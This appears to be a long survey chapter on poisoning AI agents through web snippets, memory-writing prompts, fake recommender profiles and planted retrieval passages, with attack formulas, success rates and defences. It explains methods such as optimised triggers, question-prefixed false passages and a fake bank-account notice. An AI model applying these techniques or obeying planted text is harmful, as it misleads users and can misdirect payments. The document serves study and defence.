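*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) included the search step in its tests. Deep-research agents run many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers found that related questions often led these agents to the same Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to. For each topic, they chose the page that came up most often and simulated adding about 13 words to its search snippet, without changing the live web. The added words promoted a name, such as that of a made-up restaurant.

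| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the altered snippet | Reports naming the promoted item, all runs | Reports naming it, when the search returned the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

OmniThink was the most resistant, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to an extra selection step that keeps only the three passages closest in meaning to the query. The topic also mattered. When the altered snippet was retrieved, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, compared with 0% to 30% for an unknown cryptocurrency.

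Filters didn't help much. One common filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but the altered snippets were more fluent than ordinary Reddit posts, so it would have removed ordinary posts instead. Blocking all user-written pages stopped the attack but also removed honest advice. After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there.

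Li and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the attacker rewrites a page without adding false statements or commands. The rewritten page has more of what models tend to favour, such as statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing. Good pages also have these features, so a filter that penalised these features would remove useful sources too. The researchers instead trained a ranking model to place the original page and another relevant page above the rewritten one. They also gave the answering model written guidance on using sources, based on earlier successes and failures. Across seven attack methods and five models, these measures reduced the average attack success rate from 50.32% to 6.20% and retained 94.12% of the use of honest evidence.

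That approach treats the rewritten page as an attack, but a business might make the same changes for ordinary reasons. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) says that traditional search optimisation encourages site owners to match their wording to likely queries, and that the same practice can make a model recommend them even if their claims are false. Google's policies now count attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search results as spam. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google made this clarification on 15 May and added no new rules.

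### Companies that told assistants to remember them

GEO usually affects the answer to one question at a time. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026), published in February, describes companies that were trying to influence every later answer by getting into an assistant's memory, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and similar links sometimes arrived by e-mail. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained the request for a summary that the visitor expected, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts included full marketing copy with product features.

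Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in e-mail traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including website plugins and a code package called CiteMET. Promoters described the tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

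These figures count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the entry or how many recommendations changed as a result, so the study doesn't measure write, retrieval or end-to-end success. In one demonstration, a fictional website appeared among an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source after a click. Microsoft said that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. The study's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a recommended supplier is hypothetical.

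Every prompt included an instruction to remember something, so the companies depended on the agent obeying it. Their text arrived in the user's own input box, which gave them an advantage over someone who hides a command in a web page. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a paper on attacks through social media, distinguishes how biased content reaches an agent from how the instruction to keep it arrives. The companies used a single link to deliver both.

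Microsoft advises security teams to look for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This check could catch many of the prompts in the study, but it would miss a page that is written to seem worth saving and contains no such instruction.

### What carries over to agent memory

Link farms show the risk in any memory system that treats agreement between entries as evidence. Suppose a criminal sends the shop's agent ten e-mails that mention the same false account number. If the system gives each stored entry its own weight, the ten entries can support one another just as a link farm's fake pages do. Counting them as one source would remove that advantage, but only if the system records where each entry came from and can tell that the same person sent them all.

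TrustRank suggests that developers who assign trust scores to memories should start from sources that an attacker can't easily create. For an agent, the user is a natural seed. What the shop owner says about the supplier's bank details can count for more than anything in an incoming e-mail, and no expert has to check a thousand sites first. But the buttons in Microsoft's study put a company's words into the user's input box. A system that trusted everything in that box would treat the company's claim as a seed.

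Like a search engine, an agent that distrusts unfamiliar sources can also reject honest newcomers. If the supplier really changes banks, its notice may come from a new address with no history. An agent that ignores every unfamiliar source would keep paying the old account.

Other parts of the search engines' defence depend on scale. A search engine indexes links across the whole web, so it can compare a suspicious group of sites with millions of others. An agent usually has only one user's history, in which the supplier's account number may appear only once or twice. The agent may have no independent source to check the number against, and no pattern to reveal an attack. A company that runs assistants for many users could look for the same text arriving in many accounts, as Microsoft did with links in e-mail, but a program on one person's computer can't do this alone.

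Search engines can also correct a mistake centrally. When Google demotes or removes a page, later results change for everyone the decision covers. But an agent that has saved a claim from that page keeps its own copy even after the page is gone from the web.

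## What did recommender systems learn from fake users?

Recommender systems suggest films, products or posts based partly on what other people like. Many use collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Such a system looks for users whose ratings resemble a person's own, then uses their opinions of a film to predict what that person will think of it.

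In a shilling attack, also known as profile injection, an attacker adds fake users whose ratings push an item up or down. Anyone who can open an account can do this without breaking into the system, because the system treats every account's ratings as evidence.

### How three fake neighbours change a prediction

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested such attacks on a standard method called k-nearest neighbours. To predict a user's rating of an item, the system finds the k people who have rated that item and whose other ratings correlate most closely with the user's. It then calculates:

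prediction = user's average + Σ[w × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] / Σw

Here w is the similarity between the neighbour and the user. Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for people who rate everything high or low.

Suppose k is 5, all neighbours count equally, and everyone has the same average rating. The formula then reduces to the plain average of the neighbours' ratings. If the five neighbours rate a film 2, 2, 2, 3 and 1, the prediction is 10/5 = 2.0. An attacker adds three profiles that match the user more closely than the real neighbours do, and each of them rates the film 5. They displace the three least similar neighbours, who gave it 2, 3 and 1. The ratings are now 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, so the prediction rises to 19/5 = 3.8, although no real user has changed a rating. With the full formula, the closer matches would also carry more weight and push the prediction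 higher.

Early attackers could choose between three simple ways to make fake profiles resemble those of users they had never met. All three give the target item the highest possible rating, but they differ in how they rate other items. In a random attack, the fake profiles rate other items at random around the average for the whole system. In an average attack, they rate each item close to its own average, which many sites publish. In a bandwagon attack, they give top marks to a few very popular items, which many real users have also rated highly, so the attacker only has to know what is popular.

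Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, with 7,463 users and almost a million ratings. They promoted 22 films, from obscure titles to long-standing favourites. Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations included 0.57 of these films on average. Adding 100 average-attack profiles raised that by 1,918%, to about 11.5. The random attack raised it by 1,649%.

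The system's mean error rose by just 0.019 on a five-point scale, so an operator who watched only that number could easily miss the attack. Lam and Riedl didn't try to hide the fake users, who would have been easy to find in other ways because each had rated every film in the system.

When the researchers repeated some tests with 500 neighbours instead of 20, the system was slightly easier to attack overall. Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote. The system can only choose neighbours who have rated the film, so a new release has few real neighbours to compete with the fake ones. Lam and Riedl suggested starting new items with ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics.

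Changing the prediction rule made a bigger difference. An item-based version predicts a user's rating of an item by averaging that user's own ratings of similar items. Fake users can affect which items look similar, but they can't supply the ratings that go into the average. The strongest attack on this version raised the number of promoted films per list from 0.24 to about 0.8. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) also found that nearest-neighbour methods can be highly vulnerable to manipulation, while two other classes of algorithm are relatively robust.

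### Letting an algorithm write the profiles

Matrix factorisation, a later method with no neighbours to displace, describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The system learns these lists by fitting them to the known ratings, so a fake rating can shift an item's list and affect the predictions for everyone.

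*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for finding the most damaging fake ratings. It starts with random fake ratings and trains the recommender on the real and fake users together. It then calculates how a small change in each fake rating would affect the attacker's goal, adjusts the ratings to advance that goal, and repeats. The attacker may want to promote an item, make predictions worse in general, or promote an item while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. The method assumes the attacker knows the recommender's algorithm, its settings and the ratings, so it tests something close to the worst case.

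The first version had an obvious flaw. Its fake users rated randomly chosen films, while real people mostly rate popular ones, and a statistical test could tell the two groups apart (p < 0.05). The second version favours sets of fake ratings that score highly on this measure:

β × attacker's gain − Σ (fake rating − item's average)² / (2 × item's variance)

The second term penalises ratings that differ from what real users give. A small β makes the fake users more ordinary but less effective. With β = 0.6, the same test no longer showed a significant difference (p ≈ 0.7), and the attack was only slightly weaker.

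*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes an attack designed to get a target item into users' top-ten lists, since raising its predicted rating does little if it still ranks 500th. The algorithm builds one fake user at a time and concentrates on the 400 real users who most affect the target's predicted ratings. Each fake user gives the target the top rating and also rates up to 20 other items. The algorithm selects these items but draws their ratings from around each item's average, much as in the old average attack.

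One test of the method used data from the review site Yelp with 11,534 users. Before the attack, a target item appeared in the top-ten lists of 0.15% of real users. Adding fake users equal to 0.5% of the user base, or about 58 accounts, raised this to 22.6%. This result is for an attacker with full knowledge of the system. The attack also worked when the attacker knew only some of the ratings, but it worked better when the attacker knew more of them.

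### Why fake profiles are hard to detect

Fang and colleagues also tested a detector that classified users as fake or real from six statistics, such as how far a user's ratings lay from each item's average. They trained a separate classifier for each attack, using 800 of that attack's fake users and 800 real ones. This favours the defender, who would rarely have so many confirmed examples of a new attack. The researchers then removed every account the classifier flagged and measured again how many real users had the target in their top ten.

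| Attack on Yelp data | 0.5% fake users | Same, after removal | 3% fake users | Same, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, random choice of items | 16.2% | 0.6% | 49.2% | 33.0% |
| Li and colleagues, imitating real users | 17.6% | 2.8% | 51.3% | 36.7% |
| Fang and colleagues | 22.6% | 4.7% | 54.3% | 39.7% |

Detection helped against the smaller attacks. It reduced the effect of Fang and colleagues' 58 accounts by about four-fifths, although the result was still 47 times the level without an attack. With 3% fake users, it removed only about a quarter of the effect. Imitation mattered most in the smaller attacks. With 0.5% fake users, those that imitated real users kept more than four times as much of their reach after removal as those that rated random items.

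Detectors look for unusual profiles, but attackers can make fake ones look ordinary because average ratings and popular items are largely public. Each fake profile still has to rate the target item highly, but one high rating from one account is not suspicious. Stronger evidence appears when many otherwise ordinary accounts favour the same obscure item, and a small attack leaves less of this evidence.

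Newer attacks fake more than ratings. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) generate written reviews to go with the fake ratings, because poor-quality reviews had made earlier fakes less effective and easier to notice. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) adds user attributes for systems that use them.

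### Promoting an item through another item

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of accounts an attacker needs. The attack first looks for an intermediate item that is easy to promote to the intended audience. Fake users then interact with both this item and the target. The recommender learns that people who like one tend to like the other, so promoting the intermediate item also promotes the target. The attacker needs some public data from the platform or a similar one, but doesn't need to know which algorithm it uses.

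On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts raised the share of targeted users who saw a promoted book in their top 20 from zero to 1.14%. Those accounts equaled 0.1% of the users in the part of the data the attacker used. Five accounts raised the share to 0.38%. An earlier attack that promoted the book directly had no effect with either five or ten accounts. The 1.14% was for targeted users with similar tastes, and the share was 0.40% for users chosen at random.

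These effects are small, but the attack also needs few fake accounts. Mao and colleagues say that attackers previously had to control at least 1% of users in most cases, though Fang and colleagues had already achieved much larger effects with 0.5% on Yelp. The comparison depends heavily on the data and on what the attacker knows. Even a few accounts still have to get past registration checks and bot detection. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the two items appearing together so consistently could also expose the attack.

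### When the user is an AI agent

In the attacks so far, fake users mislead a system that serves real people. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, reversed this by studying an AI agent that manages someone's social media account, and whose own likes lead the recommender astray. The recommender uses a language model to turn posts and the user's profile into embeddings. It then scores each post:

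score = similarity to profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

The attacker publishes five stages of posts all at once and never has to react to what the agent does. The first stage closely matches the user's profile, and each later stage moves further away from it. The agent likes some posts at each stage, which raises the score of the next stage.

The formula shows how far this can go. Suppose an ordinary post needs a similarity of 0.8 to the profile to make the top 100, and the agent's recent likes are all near-identical posts from the attacker with a similarity of s. Another such post scores almost s × (1 + 1) = 2s. If ordinary posts spread evenly around the profile, one at the threshold has a similarity of about 0.8s to the liked posts, so it scores 0.8 × (1 + 0.8s). The attacker's post wins if:

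2s > 0.8 + 0.64s

The agent's likes have therefore lowered the value s must exceed for the attacker's posts from 0.8 to 0.8/1.36, or about 0.59.

In simulations with 50 user profiles, 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 from the attacker, the agent saw ten posts in each of 400 rounds. Across six language models, an average of 48 to 68 of the attacker's posts became candidates for the feed even though they were too far from the profile to qualify on similarity alone. The agent liked 32 to 57 of them. Posts from the last stage filled half the feed after about 180 to 250 rounds.

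Two of the models liked the attacker's posts about as often as ordinary ones, so the posts didn't have to be unusually attractive. Xing and colleagues saw a similar pattern when OpenClaw managed the account. But they left out other users' activity, the age of posts and the popularity of authors, all of which could weaken the loop on a real platform. The attacker also needs to know the user's profile.

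### Letting raters earn their influence

A platform can limit how much damage any user can do instead of trying to identify fake users. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises the influence limiter, a method they introduced in 2007. It requires raters to earn influence by improving predictions.

Suppose the system is making predictions for a user named Ana. Each time someone else rates an item, the system records how much that rating changed the prediction for her. If Ana later rates the item herself, the system can check whether the change made the prediction more or less accurate. It credits the rater for any improvement and charges them for any harm. Before their next rating can affect her predictions, it scales down their influence so that:

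largest possible harm ≤ net improvement so far + c/n

The platform chooses n, the number of fake identities it wants to withstand, and c, the total damage it will accept. With n = 100 and c = 1, a new rater can add at most 0.01 to the prediction error. A rater who has reduced the error by 0.05 can later increase it by up to 0.06, for a net damage of at most 0.01. An attacker with 100 identities can therefore cause no more than 1 unit of net damage across all items, however they time their ratings. They can still use honest ratings to gain influence for a dishonest one, but they must first help Ana almost as much as they later harm her.

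The guarantee holds regardless of how many raters are honest, provided the attacker has no more than n identities and some mild technical conditions are met. It counts only the immediate effect of each rating on a prediction, so it doesn't cover the damage a false rating might do by distorting how the system interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious gap because attackers can often anticipate how a well-known algorithm will respond.

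This defense also makes the system ignore some good advice, because honest newcomers, like fake ones, start with almost no influence. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). This bound grows slowly with n because each gain in influence allows a larger one next time. With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 only doubles log(n/c).

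They also proved that no method with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. At first, an informed rater looks much like someone guessing at random, so a system that limits one must also limit the other. If an attacker could create unlimited identities, a robust system would have to ignore everyone. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) later extended work on such guarantees to users who deal directly with one another and may benefit differently from the same exchange.

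### Memories that gain weight through use

Some memory systems have a feedback loop like the one in *The Like Trap*. In the village simulation by Park and colleagues, each recall resets an entry's recency, so a planted memory recalled for a harmless question is more likely to be recalled later for an important one. Frequent recall shows that the selection rule favours an entry, not that the entry is true.

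An agent could instead follow the influence limiter and give an entry or its source more weight only when it has improved a result. New entries would start with almost no weight. The same idea could apply to records of past successes that an agent imitates. But this approach depends on feedback, and an agent gets much less of it than a film site does. Ana can rate a film the evening she watches it. If the shop's agent pays the wrong account, the payment goes through without an error, and the owner may hear nothing until the supplier complains weeks later. If the agent counts the lack of complaints as success, it would give the false account number more weight in the meantime.

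An agent also has few independent sources to compare, like a recommender handling a new film. An attacker can easily create thousands of e-mail addresses, so limiting each sender to a small amount of influence offers little protection. When an agent merges a false entry with others or draws new conclusions from it, the damage spreads in a way the limiter's proof does not cover.

The stakes also vary more for agents than for recommender systems. A criminal could send the shop thirty accurate notices about delivery times and then one with a false account number. The limiter's bound holds only if the system measures help and harm in the same unit. If that unit is money, thirty correct delivery times are worth very little compared with a misdirected payment, so the sender would never gain enough influence to change the account. The real supplier wouldn't either, so the owner would have to confirm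 any change of bank details directly.

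## What did attacks on document retrieval show about winning a similarity search?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model, which uses them along with its training to write an answer. The search usually compares embeddings and returns the k most similar passages. Many agents recall memories the same way, so attacks on RAG show what it takes for a planted text to win such a search.

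### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The search must return the planted text for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and that text must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

These conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. The researchers therefore built each planted text from two parts. A language model wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. The researchers tested whether a model given only this passage would repeat the false answer, and if it didn't, they had the passage rewritten. They then put the question in front of the passage. An attacker can do this without access to the retriever, the part of the system that computes embeddings and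 ranks texts.

The tests used collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, with 100 questions for each. The researchers planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. On the smallest collection, the researchers also tried each part on its own:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
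|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

A copy of the question alone filled every place in the search results but almost never misled the model. The false passage without the question misled the model on most questions, even though it filled only about half the places. On the 5.2-million-text collection, the false passage alone misled the model every time, so adding the question made no difference there.

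A large collection offered little protection, because a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the question. The same attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions against a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The number of planted texts mattered more. When the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, the model often received only planted texts. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five. A later attack, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses only one planted text per question. Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance, but rewording it only reduced the success rate to between 79% and 93%. The rate was lower, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that could search repeatedly and reason between searches.

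### One text for many questions

Attackers often know what people will ask about but not how they will phrase it. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, had already shown how to make one text rank highly for many questions. Their attack, called corpus poisoning, looks for a text p with the highest average similarity to a sample of n queries:

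average similarity = (q₁ · p + q₂ · p + … + qₙ · p)/n = q̄ · p

Here q̄ is the average of the query embeddings. The second step follows because averaging the dot products (the top part of the cosine formula) gives the same result as averaging the queries first. The attacker can therefore aim at one average point instead of many queries.

Finding words that land near that point is harder, because you can't change a word by a tiny amount. The algorithm starts with an ordinary passage and picks one token. It uses the retriever's gradients to estimate how each possible replacement would change the score and find promising substitutes. It repeats this for 5,000 steps. To produce several passages, it groups similar queries and writes one passage for each group.

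Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results for a question that the algorithm hadn't used. In one test on a retriever called Contriever, a single passage succeeded for 84% of these questions. Four other retrievers were much harder to attack. One passage succeeded for at most 1% of questions, and 50 passages succeeded for 19% to 81%.

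The passages worked across subjects but not across retrievers. Fifty passages optimised on general questions also appeared in the results for 94% of questions about finance. Passages made for one retriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on another, and never on a keyword search. The passages were also largely nonsense. In tests by Zou and colleagues, such texts made up 99% of the retrieved results but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time.

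In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) kept the attacker's message intact at the start of each passage and optimised only the 100 tokens that followed it. Their attack, GASLITE, needs access to the retriever's weights, which anyone can download for many popular models. The researchers chose a topic, such as Harry Potter, built the passages using half of the real search queries about it, and tested the passages on the other half.

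With six of the nine retrievers tested, planting ten passages in a collection of 8.8 million was enough to reach the top ten results for most unseen queries on a topic, on average across eight topics. When the attacker knew the query, a single planted passage ranked first every time with all nine. Queries on unrelated subjects were much harder to cover. With most retrievers, even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of them. Two newer embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT, were about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine, and a third, Stella, was slightly more resistant.

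In one test, ten copies of an ordinary advertisement for an invented phone brand never reached the top ten results for unseen queries about buying a phone. With the optimised tokens added, the brand appeared for 76% of those queries. The iPhone appeared about as often, and more than 100,000 passages in the collection mentioned it.

The researchers also reused ten of their Harry Potter passages against OpenWebUI, a chat application they had loaded with the seven novels. The search returned a planted passage for 65% of 20 questions, but only 35% of the answers were hostile to the character. A filter for unnatural text caught the basic version of GASLITE. Versions that also optimised for fluency, or used fewer tokens, got past the filter and kept most of their success.

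### Why one text can be close to everything

A text that ranks highly for many unrelated queries is called a hub. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes natural hubs as a well-known feature of high-dimensional spaces and shows that attackers can make far stronger ones.

If query embeddings are arranged like the ribs of a partly open umbrella, each 30° from the shaft, opposite ribs are 60° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A text whose embedding lies along the shaft has a similarity of 0.87 to every query, so it would outrank a legitimate text that scored 0.80 for one of them. If the umbrella opens until each rib is 80° from the shaft, the central text scores only 0.17 and is unlikely to win any search.

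Some embedding models crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone instead of spreading them evenly in all directions, a property called anisotropy. Even two random texts then have a high similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that more anisotropic retrievers tended to be easier to attack. For example, E5 was more anisotropic than MiniLM and consistently more vulnerable. This is a correlation, and the researchers left the question of cause to future work. Legitimate texts also score higher in a narrow cone, so a malicious text near the cone's center faces stronger competition.

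An attack's success also depends on how the retriever measures similarity. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the arrows, but some retrievers use the plain dot product, which doesn't. For the query (3, 4), a text at (4, 3) has a dot product of 24, while a text at (10, 0) has one of 30. The second text wins even though its cosine similarity is only 0.6, compared with 0.96 for the first. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that dot-product retrievers were more vulnerable and that their attack exploited this by producing very long embeddings. Contriever, which earlier work usually tested, was exceptionally weak, so results based on it can exaggerate the danger for other retrievers. The main PoisonedRAG results also used Contriever with the dot product, but switching to cosine similarity barely changed them, because a copied question already points in nearly the same direction as the query.

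A defender can look for hubs by counting how often each text appears in search results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports that hubs appear for 20% to 50% of queries or more, compared with 2% to 5% for normal documents. The rate for normal documents fits a small collection. If each search returns k of N texts, the average text appears for k/N of queries. With ten initial results per search, that is about 2.9% of queries in a Memora store of 344 entries, but only about one in a million in a collection of 8.8 million.

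Counting how often each entry is retrieved is a less reliable way to spot hubs in an agent's memory, because useful entries can also come up constantly. The shop's agent may recall its main supplier's details for half of all requests. Attackers can also limit a hub to one subject. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* found that defences designed for natural hubs didn't work against these narrower ones.

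### Moving the query to the planted memory

Corpus poisoning places a text near the queries that people already make. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead attacks agents by optimising a trigger that moves a later query close to the planted memories.

Each planted memory pairs an earlier request containing the trigger with a harmful action, which the agent may then imitate as an example. The algorithm chooses the trigger by minimising:

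−(average distance from ordinary memories) + λ × (average distance from the centre of the triggered requests)

The first part, uniqueness, pushes requests containing the trigger away from the main clusters of ordinary memories. The second, compactness, pulls those requests together, and λ sets the balance between the two. The trigger therefore moves a request into an otherwise empty region where the planted memories are its nearest neighbours. Requests without the trigger stay elsewhere, so the agent still works normally on them. The algorithm also favours triggers that read naturally and lead the model to the harmful action.

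In tests on three agents, Chen and colleagues planted 20 entries among a driving agent's 23,000 past experiences, four among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and two among the 700 experiences of an agent that handled health records. The paper gives the planted share as below 0.1%, but two in 700 is nearly 0.3%.

On average, all recalled entries were planted in 81% of tests, and the harmful outcome occurred in 63%. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which Lin and colleagues repeat in their survey, but that figure matches the 81% rate for retrieval, not the 63% rate for harmful outcomes.

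The health agent originally had only four experiences in memory. Almost every attack the researchers tried on it worked, so they enlarged its memory to make the test harder. An agent with a new user may be similarly vulnerable, because its memory holds few legitimate entries that could be retrieved instead of a planted one.

To use AgentPoison, an attacker must be able to write entries directly into the store and get the trigger into a later request. The attacker also needs access to an embedding model to optimise the trigger, though the triggers often worked on other models too, including an OpenAI model that the researchers could only query. The direct-writing requirement matters most for agent memory, where *MemPoison* argues that earlier attacks of this kind fail once a system extracts and rewrites its memories.

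### Chunks, rerankers and keywords

Many current RAG systems do more than a single similarity search. They cut documents into short pieces, called chunks, before computing embeddings. After the search, a second model called a reranker reads each candidate together with the question and reorders the candidates.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedRAG and two newer attacks on language models ranging from older ones to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. With a similarity search alone, the attacks produced the attacker's answer for 84% to 96% of questions. Adding chunking and reranking reduced this to between 12% and 37%.

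Splitting documents into chunks can separate the parts of a planted text that make it rank highly from the parts that contain the false answer. When the researchers used chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk was typically only about a third as similar to the question as the whole text was. The reranker then ranked passages higher if they made sense on their own and answered the question directly.

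Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for the whole process. It writes passages that each contain the topic and the false answer, shifts the chunk boundaries at random during optimisation, and uses a similar reranker in place of the real one. This attack succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions. Optimising only for the similarity search cut success on one test from 92% to 14%. The extra steps therefore stop most attacks that ignore them, but protect much less against an attacker who can practise on a similar system. Four published defences, including some that compare the retrieved texts with one another, still left success at 65% to 86%.

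Keyword search adds a different obstacle. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined an embedding search with BM25, a keyword measure related to tf-idf:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

The attack used two documents, one mostly harmless and one with the harmful content, and both had to reach the top five search results. In a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, 38% of 50 attacks got both documents into the top five when the search used embeddings alone. None did when the search combined embeddings with keyword matching, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The attack optimised its wording for the embedding model, which did little to match the query's keywords.

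When Thornton optimised the documents for both searches, 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded. That test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from the full collection. Combined search also failed to keep planted documents out of results from a Wikipedia sample, where all 25 attacks reached the top five under every setting. Thornton counted these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless queries and would have been easy to notice.

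Mem0's current search also uses keywords, so it may resist texts optimised only for embeddings. The search has no obvious advantage against PoisonedRAG's simpler method, because a text that copies the question matches the question's keywords as well as its meaning.

Models didn't always follow the planted documents that the search returned. In 15 scenarios, Thornton gave five models both planted documents along with five harmless ones. GPT-5.3 repeated the harmful instructions in seven scenarios and Llama 4 in 14.

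### When the system rewrites what it stores

GraphRAG is a form of RAG in which a language model reads the documents and builds a knowledge graph from them, with summaries of groups of related entities. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tested PoisonedRAG on such a system and then designed an attack for it, called GragPoison. The numbers below are the share of target questions on which each attack succeeded:

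| Subject | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

PoisonedRAG became less effective partly because the model that built the graph sometimes left out the attacker's claim. When true and false statements appeared together, the model tended to record the true one. GraphRAG also ranks facts higher when they involve well-connected entities, and an entity that appears only in a planted text has few connections. Liang and colleagues didn't use the version of PoisonedRAG that optimises exact wording, because the graph-building step often paraphrases or cuts such text.

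GragPoison targets facts that several questions depend on. Suppose a company's graph records which bank a supplier uses. Questions about where to send a payment and which payment form to use both depend on that fact, so replacing it with a false one can affect both answers. In the tests, each replaced fact affected an average of 2 to 3.5 questions.

A simple contradiction might alert the model, so the planted text explains that the old fact was true until a certain date and gives a reason for the change. The attacker then adds supporting facts that connect the new entity to others, which raises the new entity's rank. Adding three supporting facts raised success by roughly 40% to 60%.

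The false notice about a supplier's new bank details has a similar form. It is consistent with the old account having been correct, so a system that tracks dates, such as Graphiti, could record the change as an ordinary update.

Most other attacks on RAG assume that the system stores the planted text word for word, apart from cutting it into chunks. A copied question or 100 optimised tokens can only help if the search compares the query with those exact words. This assumption often fails for agent memory because the system may extract or merge material before saving it, as Yang and colleagues note. If Mem0 reduced a GASLITE passage to a one-sentence fact, it would probably drop the optimised tokens, and the embedding would come from the new sentence.

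Some memory systems, such as A-Mem and Letta, keep the original wording, so attacks that depend on exact words are more likely to work on them. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, so a search can retrieve the attacker's meaning only if the rewrite preserves it.

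## How does planted material get chosen for saving?

An attacker who can't write to an agent's memory directly has to get the agent to select the material for saving. Researchers have shown four ways to do this. The attacker can repeat a claim until the agent includes it in a summary, state a false fact that fits a vague saving policy, word an entry so that its key parts survive extraction and rewriting, or get the agent to attribute someone else's statement to its own user.

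### Repeating a claim until a summary keeps it

Dash and colleagues point out that compaction prompts usually don't instruct the summarising model to separate the user's words from the text of a web page or file. A repeated claim can therefore look important even if one author wrote every mention of it.

Suppose the shop's agent reads a long supplier catalogue that repeats a claim in three places, worded differently each time, that regular customers don't need to confirm a change of bank details. The agent may reduce this to a single line in its summary saying that no confirmation is needed. That line doesn't show that the claim came only from the catalogue, or that the shop owner never agreed to it.

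The benchmark by Dash and colleagues includes 600 cases of this kind, which they ran on OpenClaw and HERMES with the model GPT-OSS-120B and each agent's default settings. After each session, a judging model checked whether any stored entry carried the attacker's meaning. It found such an entry in 45.10% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.17% on HERMES. HERMES compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, about a page of text, so a hostile document can easily trigger compaction.

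These figures don't isolate the effect of repetition. Some of the documents phrased the repeated claim as a command, and the benchmark doesn't include the same documents with the claim stated only once.

### False facts that fit a vague policy

Policy-conformant fact injection gives a rough idea of how a claim fares when it appears once and contains no command. The table shows write success for all six attack classes in the benchmark:

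| Attack class | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Conditional command insertion | 67.89% | 76.00% |
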